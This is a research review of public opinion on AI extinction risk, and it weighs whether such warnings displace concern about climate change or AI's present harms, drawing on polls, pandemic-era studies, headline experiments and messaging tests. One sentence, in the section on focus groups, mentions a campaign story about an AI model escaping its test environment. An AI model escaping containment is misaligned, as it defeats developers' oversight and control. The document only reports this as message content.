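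Friedman's study suggests that convincing people a danger is large will not necessarily make them want to put it first. The study applies only loosely to AI, because the risks Friedman examined were already killing people, while there are no mortality statistics for extinction. Doubts about the role of government also seem a poor explanation for the low priority of AI, since 86% of respondents in the September Quinnipiac University Poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

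In YouGov's April 2026 survey, fewer people were very concerned about AI causing the end of the human race (18%) than about any of the 15 other possible harms it covered. The shares for those harms ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of social biases to 63% for misleading fake video and audio, with the loss of human jobs at 45%. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

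In Britain, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported a similar result during the 2023 AI Safety Summit, when newspapers were giving extinction risk heavy coverage. When thinking about AI, 18% of Britons thought first of the survival of humanity, while 50% thought first of jobs and society. Neither figure had changed much since YouGov last asked. These polls give little support to critics who fear that talk of extinction has made the public forget AI's more immediate harms.

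### How the form of the question changes the ranking

AI ranks last of the four dangers in each survey below, but by very different margins. The two British results come from *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), which compares its own survey with an earlier YouGov poll.

| Survey and form of question | AI | Climate change | Pandemic | Nuclear war or weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
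| US, April 2023: concern about each danger, asked separately | 46% | 52% | 53% | 66% |
| Britain, 2023: choose up to three causes of extinction from a list | 17% | 38% | 29% | 55% |
| US, August 2025: choose up to three causes of extinction from a list | 16% | 34% | 26% | 55% |
| Britain, July–August 2024: name three causes of extinction in one's own words | 9% | 58% | 37% | 42% |

AI was 6 points behind climate change when pollsters asked about each danger separately, and 49 points behind when people had to name the dangers themselves. These polls also differed in country and year, but the two list questions gave almost the same figures in different countries two years apart, which suggests that the form of the question matters more than the country or year.

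Many people say they worry about a wide range of threats when a poll doesn't limit how many they can pick. In the YouGov poll of April 2023, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes of extinction listed. When Americans had to choose from a list in August 2025, 2% chose aliens.

Naming a cause also appears to raise concern. In the same poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race when asked before any cause was mentioned. When asked about nuclear weapons causing it, 66% were concerned, although anyone with that concern should logically be concerned about extinction in general. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, which is no higher than the usual figure for AI alone.

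People's stated concern about a threat also doesn't always match how likely they think it is. In April 2023, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the two figures were close, at 44% and 46%. Elsey and Moss mention an earlier American survey that asked for the percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1% and the median was around 15%, so a journalist could accurately report either as the public's view.

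Smaller changes in wording sometimes make little difference. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with a warning from technology leaders, and 60% with both the warning and a reply from critics. Only about 330 people saw each version, so the poll could have missed a difference of a few points but not a very large one.

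Open questions don't suggest answers. Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They used a language model to sort the replies into categories and checked the sorting by hand. Nearly everyone gave three answers, while people in the British list poll had mostly picked two, so most dangers should have been named more often than in that poll. Climate change and pandemics were, but the share naming AI fell from 17% to 9%. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of extinction by AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

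Climate change ranked above nuclear weapons in that survey partly because of how the answers were sorted. Many people wrote only "war", which went into a separate category. All kinds of war and weapons of mass destruction together come to 75%, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems combined.

Limiting people to three answers also makes dangers compete in the results, whether or not worry about one reduces worry about another. When YouGov gave Americans such a list in August 2025, 18% of Republicans but only 12% of Democrats chose AI, even though Democrats are at least as worried about AI on most other questions. Democrats may have used up their choices on climate change and pandemics. Elsey and Moss noticed something similar in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to mention AI most and were much less likely to mention climate change,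 which left them another answer to use. If AI rises on such a list while climate change falls, the limit on answers may fully explain both changes.

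## Surveys and social media data from COVID-19: did the pandemic displace climate change?

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 closed schools and workplaces across much of the world and filled the news for months. If people have a finite pool of worry, this should have made them worry less about climate change. Several research teams could test this because they had surveyed large samples about climate change before the virus spread and could survey the same people again.

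The pandemic was a natural experiment, an outside event that does roughly what a researcher would do in a laboratory. It frightened whole populations for reasons unrelated to their views on the climate. If concern about the climate fell afterwards, that fall could not have caused the pandemic. The direction of cause is seldom so easy to establish from ordinary polls.

Unlike a laboratory experiment, though, the pandemic had no control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of fearing the virus from the effects of everything else that happened in 2020. Lockdowns stopped climate marches, millions of people feared for their jobs, and emissions fell as traffic thinned, which may have made warming look less urgent. Any of these could have reduced concern about climate change even in someone who didn't fear the virus. The pandemic may also have increased concern. Fear of one danger can spread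 to similar ones, which psychologists call affect generalisation, and COVID-19 and climate change are both global dangers on which governments rely on scientists for advice. If a survey finds no change in concern, these opposite effects may have cancelled out.

### Concern about climate change barely moved

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations, a very small effect. Belief rose slightly on four of the five questions about whether climate change was real and caused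 by people.

In the second survey, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK, the two were almost level, at 42% and 43%. The word "future" probably led more people to choose climate change, since many expected the pandemic to end.

The study's weak point is its starting date. Between April 2019 and the first lockdown, Britons saw school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires. Concern might have risen until early 2020 and then fallen, which the two surveys would not have detected. Evensen and colleagues doubt this because only 3% of the sample said that they or a relative had joined the school strikes, and people who had heard of these events did not change their views more than people who had not.

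A Norwegian panel avoids the problem because its first survey took place in January 2020, just before the virus reached the country. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, compared the answers that 7,998 people gave then and in January 2021 to the question "How worried are you about climate change?" Average worry among everyone who answered in each year fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

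The finite pool of worry predicts such a decline, but the details don't fit it. Among the 2,065 of these people who also reported how much they worried about themselves or a relative catching the virus, those who worried more did not show a larger fall in climate worry. People born since 1980 showed no significant fall, although they feared the virus about as much as most older people did. Something other than fear of infection probably caused the decline. It could still have been another effect of the pandemic, such as fear for jobs, which the analysis did not cover. This was also a weak test, because Norway had few deaths and its people were not very afraid of infection.

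Surveys elsewhere found steady or rising concern about the climate. GlobeScan (2020) polled 27 countries and, among those it had also surveyed in 2019, found a significant change only in China, where concern rose by five points. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) describes a German panel surveyed in the days before and after Chancellor Angela Merkel's televised address on the virus on March 18, 2020. Concern did not fall, and it seems to have grown for a while.

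Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, used two large sets of surveys in 28 European countries. Concern about climate change rose strongly between 2016 and 2021. It also rose slightly between 2020 and 2021, mostly in countries where it had been low. People who feared COVID-19 more were also more concerned about the climate. Stefkovics and Hortay (2022), in *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs*, had found a similar link in a survey from autumn 2020. Both abstracts describe the link as causal, but the surveys compared different people, and anxious people may worry more about everything. The rise in climate concern over time is therefore better evidence against displacement than the link between the two fears.

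The pandemic changed people's priorities. Clean Energy Wire's *Climate change remains big public concern despite pandemic* (2020) describes a survey of 7,200 adults in seven European countries, taken in December 2019 and June 2020. The share who named epidemics as the world's most pressing issue rose from 6% to 20%, while the share who named climate change fell from 32% to 28%. At least ten of the fourteen percentage points that epidemics gained therefore came from answers other than climate change. In June, 69% still said they were "quite" or "a great deal" worried about climate change, about the same as before.

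### Attention fell steeply

Counts of social media posts look very different. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (2022), Spisak, State and colleagues searched data on every link that Americans shared on Facebook for those with "climate change" or "global warming" in the title or summary. The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh collected nearly 19 million tweets that mentioned climate change, according to their university's release, *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022). Evensen and colleagues added a count of tweets to their British survey.

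| What the researchers counted | Before | During the pandemic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links shared on Facebook in the US, share about climate change | 0.25% (August 2019 – March 23, 2020) | 0.05% (March 24 – August 8, 2020) | −80% |
| Tweets sent from the UK, share containing "climate" | 0.145% (March 2019 – February 2020) | 0.064% (March – August 2020) | −56% |
| Tweets mentioning "climate change", total | 8 million (2019) | 5.6 million (2020) | −30% |
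| | | 5.3 million (2021) | −34% |

Spisak and colleagues found that the number of climate links fell as well as their share, and Smirnov and Hsieh's totals fell while Twitter gained users. This suggests that the falling share was not due only to an increase in posts about the virus.

The comparison still slightly overstates the pandemic's effect. Attention to climate change had been unusually high in the months before it, which included the strikes of September 2019 and the Australian fires. Lockdowns also meant there were fewer marches to post about. Smirnov and Hsieh's analysis avoids some of these problems by comparing climate tweets with COVID-19 cases and deaths day by day, controlling for news coverage, natural disasters and political events. Dunaief, in the newspaper column *D. None of the Above*, reports that every thousand new cases in the United States was associated with about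 40 fewer climate tweets a day, and every thousand deaths with 3,308 fewer. At that rate, a day with 3,000 American deaths, as happened the following winter, would have about 9,900 fewer climate tweets. The daily average in 2019 was about 22,000.

Attention to climate change also recovered briefly during the pandemic. In the autumn of 2020, during record wildfires, Americans went back to sharing climate links on Facebook, most of all in the western states where the fires were. In 2021, newspapers and broadcasters covered climate change more while tweets about it fell again, so a count of news articles would have been misleading about what people were discussing that year.

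### Worry and attention in one study

Smirnov and Hsieh concluded that their data supported the finite pool of worry hypothesis, but Evensen and colleagues found very little evidence for it. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) offer the best explanation of the disagreement in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, because they measured both worry and attention. Their team included Elke Weber, who had proposed the hypothesis.

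They had presented a first version of the work in 2020 as *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*. Between December 2019 and August 2020 they collected about 15,000 survey responses in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. In April 2020 they also surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 5,000 people in the United States.

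The city surveys asked people how much they worried about each of several threats, and how much they had thought about and discussed it. Sisco and colleagues estimated how the answers changed as daily COVID-19 cases rose, controlling for income, age, sex, education, political ideology, city and date. They used the logarithm of cases, so a rise from 10 to 100 counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. The estimates below come from the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, and the published ones may differ slightly.

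| Change in answers for each unit of log daily cases | Worry | Thought | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | no clear change |
| Terrorism | no clear change | −0.02 | −0.01 (weak evidence) |
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |

As COVID-19 cases rose, people thought less about climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about either. Likewise, in weeks when a larger share of tweets and news articles covered COVID-19, a smaller share covered climate change and terrorism.

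People paid more attention to the economy and jobs as COVID-19 cases rose, because the pandemic threatened both. A new danger seems to draw attention away from problems that have little to do with it and towards those it makes worse.

Worry about terrorism did not fall during the pandemic, even though stadiums and stations were empty. This is a valuable comparison because terrorism has so little in common with a virus. If the pandemic displaced other worries, and worry about climate change held up only because the pandemic reminded people of it, worry about terrorism should have fallen. On their 2020 poster, Sisco and colleagues went further and concluded that "worry begets worry". That fits the small rise for climate change in the table but is too strong for terrorism, where the estimate is practically zero.

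The American survey of April 2020 found a stronger link between the two fears, though it is weaker evidence. People who were one point more worried about COVID-19 were about half a point more worried about climate change, even among people of similar party and ideology. Something more specific than an anxious temperament must link the two, because temperament should affect other worries as well, and the increase was only 0.17 points for the economy and close to zero for illegal immigration. The link may be trust in scientists. Sisco and colleagues found that people's belief that the two dangers were related explained only part of it.

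Most of the conflict between the other studies arises because some measured worry and others measured attention. Surveys in Britain, Norway and elsewhere measured worry about climate change, which hardly changed, while Facebook and Twitter data measured attention to it, which fell sharply. Smirnov and Hsieh interpreted a fall in tweets as a fall in worry, but people can stop posting about a danger and still worry about it.

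The climate tweets that people still posted during the pandemic also expressed less fear and anger when it was worse. A larger study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found the same pattern in nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022, using three standard word lists to score the emotion in each post. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions declined during surges of COVID-19, most clearly in 2020 and less so in each of the next two years.

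This is the best evidence from the pandemic for a finite pool of worry, but it has another possible explanation. If the most frightened people switched to posting about the virus, scientists and campaign groups would have written a larger share of the remaining climate posts. The average climate post would then have sounded calmer even if no individual had become less worried. Tracking the emotions expressed by the same accounts over time would help distinguish between these explanations.

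Spisak and colleagues instead question the surveys, because people may claim to care about climate change when it sounds good, while their behaviour shows how little they care. That could well inflate the level of concern in every survey. To hide a real fall, however, the pressure to sound concerned would have had to grow during the pandemic by just enough to offset it, in many countries at once.

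The pandemic is a strong test of the complaint that AI distracts people from climate change, because the coronavirus quickly rose up Gallup's list of the country's most important problems and AI has not. If COVID-19 did not make people worry less about climate change, headlines about AI are unlikely to, though they could still take some attention from it.

### Recessions and older swings

Earlier crises seem to have done more damage to environmental causes. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?*, a study of Belgian parents, reports that participants at a 1972 United Nations conference expected the environment to dominate politics for years. The economic crisis of 1973 pushed it off the international agenda, and it returned only in 1987 with the Brundtland report on sustainable development.

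The case researchers cite most often is the 2008 financial crisis. Marasco, Romano and Sotis (2023) summarise two studies of it in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*. The British psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh found that people considered climate change much less serious in 2008 than in 2003, and attributed the drop to the approaching crisis. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal found that economic worries, above all unemployment, strongly reduced concern about the climate.

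The timing fits Whitmarsh's explanation poorly, because most of those five years came before the crisis. Guber and Bosso pointed out that party conflict and the leaked emails of climate scientists are rival explanations in the United States. The pandemic raises another problem for Whitmarsh's explanation. American unemployment rose further and faster in the spring of 2020 than it had after 2008, and in Sisco and colleagues' data worry about jobs climbed with the number of cases, but worry about climate change did not fall. Either unemployment was not the main cause after 2008, or it has to last for years before it affects other worries. Governments also replaced much of the income that people lost in 2020, which may have reduced the effect of losing a job.

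The Belgian study offers some support for the economic explanation. It followed 634 parents of Flemish schoolchildren from September 2019 to June 2020. Their average support for protecting the environment did not change significantly (from 0.737 to 0.731 on a scale from 0 to 1), and they sorted and reduced their waste slightly more. But support fell among parents who agreed that green measures should wait to save the economy, and rose among those who disagreed. However, parents answered that question only in June 2020, so those whose support had already fallen would have been more likely to agree. Their answers also explained only about 2% of the variation in how much support changed.

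Marasco and colleagues analyzed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 with a model that ecologists use for competing species and for predators and prey. By their count, concern about the economy reduced concern about the environment 61% of the time, while concern about the environment tended to raise concern about the economy. They propose a "pyramid of worries" with the economy at the base and the environment at the top, where other worries easily displace it.

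Their data cannot support that conclusion. The survey asked people for the two most important issues they personally faced, which measures priority. Because people could name only two, one issue could displace another even if they worried about both as much as before. The model then uses each issue's share of all the answers, which has the same effect. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* is right to call the evidence on the finite pool of worry mixed. It also mentions research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts, so findings from the pandemic may not apply to every crisis.

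### Whether lost attention costs a cause anything

A cause may suffer when people stop talking about it, even if they remain concerned. Smirnov told Dunaief that without a focus on climate change there is "less pressure on politicians to do something about it". Lost attention might also eventually reduce concern. Experiments described in CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) showed that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. In a survey experiment by the risk researcher Ann Bostrom and colleagues, people likewise favoured policies against whichever threat they were focusing on.

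If that effect built up over time, months of lost attention should have changed the results of surveys in 2020 and 2021, but they changed little or not at all. One reason may be that people posted far less about climate change but thought about it only slightly less. Facebook posts about it fell by 80%, while the drop in how much people told Sisco and colleagues they thought about it was barely large enough to detect.

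Support for climate policy also seems to have survived. Evensen and colleagues mention a small British survey in which support rose between May 2019 and May 2020. In Sisco and colleagues' surveys, people in China, Italy and especially the United States who worried more about COVID-19 were more in favour of measures such as a carbon tax. They also ticked more items on a list of climate actions that included giving money to environmental groups. These are comparisons between people, so they cannot show whether anyone gave more or less than before the pandemic.

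Research on governments gives no clear answer either. The Belgian study cites work showing that governments adopt stronger climate policies when they believe citizens are concerned. By that reasoning, a loss of attention does little harm as long as politicians know that concern has held up, but politicians who judged the public mood from social media in 2020 would have wrongly concluded that it had fallen. The same study cites American research in which gun control, immigration and climate change regularly drew attention but led to little or no policy response.

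None of these studies compared donations, budgets or laws before and after attention fell. Charities publish their accounts, parliaments publish their bills, and the waves of the pandemic reached countries at different times, so a researcher could test whether environmental groups raised less money, or climate bills stalled, where the virus took up most of the public's attention.

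## Experiments on whether warnings of AI extinction crowd out other concerns

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes them as writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

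Researchers can test part of this complaint with an experiment that randomly assigns who reads a warning. Unlike the COVID-19 surveys, such an experiment has a comparison group, so any difference between people who read the warning and people who didn't is due to the warning or to chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger.

### Three experiments on extinction headlines

The main evidence comes from three online experiments that the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data.

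Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style.

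Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks (such as bias, misinformation and job loss) and benefits. In February they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely it was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi decided this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately about *likelihood* within the next ten years and *impact* if the outcome occurred. In June they used all three measures.

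| Effect of reading extinction headlines on ratings of | Experiment and scale | Change compared with control group | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
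| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large. The adjusted P values account for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, because when many are tested, a few will look convincing by luck.

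The headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates of their effect on ratings of immediate harm were also positive, although only the one from February is clearly different from zero. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Relative to the length of the scale, that drop is about two thirds as large as the February effect on belief in existential harm, and it only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Distraction might well explain it, because a biased hiring program can seem minor next to the end of humanity. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop. Judging from the P value, the June result is compatible with a fall of up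 to about 0.2 points but not with one of 0.4. The paper's title is therefore a little firmer than its results justify, because they rule out a large effect on Americans better than a small one.

Participants in June considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks, but none of the three measures covered worry. Bias and misinformation already exist, so they should rate higher than extinction on any question about the next ten years. Participants also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same.

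### What five headlines can show

Participants read for a few minutes and answered immediately, so the results may not apply to people who see such headlines every week for three years. They also may not apply to people who have never seen one, since most people in 2024 had probably already come across the idea. The control group read nothing, so the measured effects include any effect of reading AI news in general.

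The experiments mostly test whether one fear of AI displaces another. Displacement should be hardest to find there, because a new reason to distrust a technology can easily make its other faults look worse. A better test would measure whether warnings about AI reduce concern about climate change or nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other issues in society were, but their published analysis concentrates on the harms of AI.

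*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that gave people more to read. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave another group excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. The 97 people analysed in this group came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change. The researchers calculated that the data on this point were about seven times more probable if there was no real change than if there was.

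That is mild evidence against displacement, since fear of extinction did not make the replacement of workers seem less likely. But Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers. For safety testing, they also asked different questions before and after the reading, which may explain some of the loss of confidence. The question about society was the same both times, so the change in those answers is more convincing.

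### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares argue that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Soares co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of this danger for years. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions.

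In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people, before and after the event, for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the people raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest did not change theirs.

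Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war rose from 73% to 85%.

A before-and-after survey without a control group can show that answers changed but seldom why. Here the surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news is an unlikely cause, and something about the evening almost certainly changed people's answers. It could have been the arguments or, even in an anonymous poll, the wish to agree with the speaker. Forty people who answered the first survey did not complete the second, and they may have been the least impressed. Having a random half of the audience answer the second survey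 before the talk, for comparison, would have removed some of these doubts.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at around 50% or more, so we can infer little about the general public from the size of the change. The survey also provides almost no evidence on whether concern about AI displaces other concerns, because Kestin and Soares did not ask about climate change or present harms from AI. People can also agree that AI belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it above either.

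### When people choose policies

Competition should be easier to find in people's views on policy, because they know governments cannot pay for everything. Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues tested this in *Credible Threat* (2020) with two dangers other than AI, the coronavirus and climate change. (This is Ann Bostrom, not Nick Bostrom.) In April 2020 they randomly assigned 3,203 American internet users to a short survey on one danger or the other. In each survey, 400 people finished with a policy question that listed six kinds of research governments might fund, three for each danger. They could tick as many as they liked.

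| Average number of policies supported, out of three | After questions on the coronavirus | After questions on climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Research against pandemics | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Research against climate change | 0.61 | 1.00 |

People favoured action on the danger they had just been asked about. After questions about the coronavirus, 64% supported none of the climate research, compared with 41% after questions about climate change. Bostrom and colleagues took this as support for a "worry budget", another name for the finite pool of worry. But they also found that people who supported more research on one danger tended to support more on the other, even among people of similar political views. They called this "crowding in", and suggested that someone who sees the need for a strong public response to one global threat is more likely to see it for another.

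The experiment can therefore be cited for either side. Both patterns can be real, because one is a difference between surveys and the other is between people. Someone who likes public research may support more of it than other people do for both dangers, and still favour whichever danger is on their mind.

Neither pattern shows that worry is limited. People selected almost the same average number of policies in the two surveys, 2.33 and 2.45. A fixed budget of worry divided in two ways could produce that result, but so could people ticking two or three boxes and moving on, and these respondents were answering questions to get access to an article on a news site or elsewhere.

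The larger problem is that every participant had first thought about either the virus or the climate. Thinking about the virus may have reduced support for climate research, or thinking about the climate may have raised it. Only the first effect would be displacement. A third group that went straight to the policy question would have made it possible to tell the two effects apart.

Some people see AI and climate change as competing priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the views of Americans who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Of these, 36% said other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change. About a quarter of the public had rejected the statement, so perhaps one in eleven Americans held this view. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that AI risk should be a priority, which invites this objection.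 Their answers don't show that hearing about AI made any of them care less about the climate, and some may have become more inclined to defend its importance.

### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners have begun to test warnings about AI against each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the last result to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling to care about dangers unconnected to their own lives.

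The researchers did not test those explanations. Their method also guarantees that some theme comes last, even though a last-place message can still persuade people. The study had no control group, and two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigners to talk about everyday harms.

In a British experiment in March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the results as an index, with environmental harms at 100, job losses at 58, damage to relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14. Over a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

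If these rankings are right, warnings of extinction can draw little public effort away from other causes, because they seldom prompt people to act. The top score for environmental harms is also some evidence against the idea that concern about AI competes with concern about the environment. Someone who objects to a data centre's use of water and power can be acting on both concerns.

Present and future harms may work well together in a single message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages as they heard them. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story that worked across all the groups began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, went on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus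 groups are small and these were not randomised, so the finding is more a hypothesis to test in an experiment than a result.

None of these researchers tested whether repeated warnings cause fatigue, and the survey evidence on fatigue is contradictory. The forum post cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls, including Seismic's own, in which it held steady at around 60%. An experiment to test for fatigue would have to send some people a warning every week for months and others only one, then compare their concern at the end.

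### Editors, funders and legislators

Critics can reasonably reply that extinction warnings could distract editors, funders and legislators even if public opinion stays the same. A committee that spends its only hearing on extinction can't also hold one on biased software, even though a newspaper reader can worry about both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Politicians may also be less indifferent to the threat than the public. According to the forum post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the threat of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

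*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out how talk of extinction is supposed to distract from present harms. Such talk is said to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, and help companies steer debate towards the future. Each step needs evidence that talk of extinction caused the effect, and that the effect took attention or resources away from present harms. For example, governments would probably consult the heads of the largest AI companies even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

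The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to argue that warnings of AI extinction distract from other concerns, now says this was wrong about individuals and has not held up for policy either. He points to cases since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in which people worried about safety and people worried about ethics benefited from each other's efforts, though they were unwilling to work together. Such cases show that the two causes can help each other, but not how often they do. Trends in funding and news coverage are also limited as evidence, because nobody knows what they would have been without the warnings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have also studied politicians' views of AI less than those of the public or experts.

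A direct test would randomise what the institutions receive. A group that lobbies on AI could let researchers choose at random which legislators get a briefing on extinction and which get an equally long one on an unrelated subject, such as road safety. Over the following session, the researchers would count the bills, questions and hearing time that each set of legislators devoted to deepfakes, biased software and climate change. Campaigners have cooperated with this kind of research before. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion in Britain on a randomised trial of climate messages that involved more than 350,000 Facebook users.

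The road safety briefing serves as a comparison because any new subject takes up legislators' time. If both groups did less on present harms than legislators who got no briefing, and by similar amounts, the cause would be limited time rather than anything particular to extinction. The critics would be right if the drop were clearly larger after the extinction briefing. But legislators talk to each other, so researchers might have to give everyone in a chamber the same briefing, and would then need many chambers to detect a modest effect.

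Funders would be easier to study. A foundation could ask several panels to divide the same real budget among the same applications. Half the panels would also consider a project on extinction risk, and the others an unrelated project of equal cost. If funding the extinction project mainly reduced grants for work on present AI harms, while funding the unrelated project reduced all other grants evenly, the extinction project would be displacing work in the way critics describe.

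## How warnings of AI extinction reached the public and governments, 2023 to 2026

Without trials of that kind, the best evidence on institutions is the historical record. It can show when warnings of AI extinction reached a large audience and what governments and companies did next, but not what they would have done without the warnings. The warnings came in two large waves, in spring 2023 and September 2026. Between the two, many politicians preferred to talk about AI's economic promise.

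### The letter and the statement of 2023

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model much more capable than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months, but none of the leading companies paused. YouGov's first poll quoted the letter's warning about "profound risks." Within a week of the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down AI development. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to warn about the dangers of AI.

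The best-known warning of that spring came on May 30, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton signed it, along with the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

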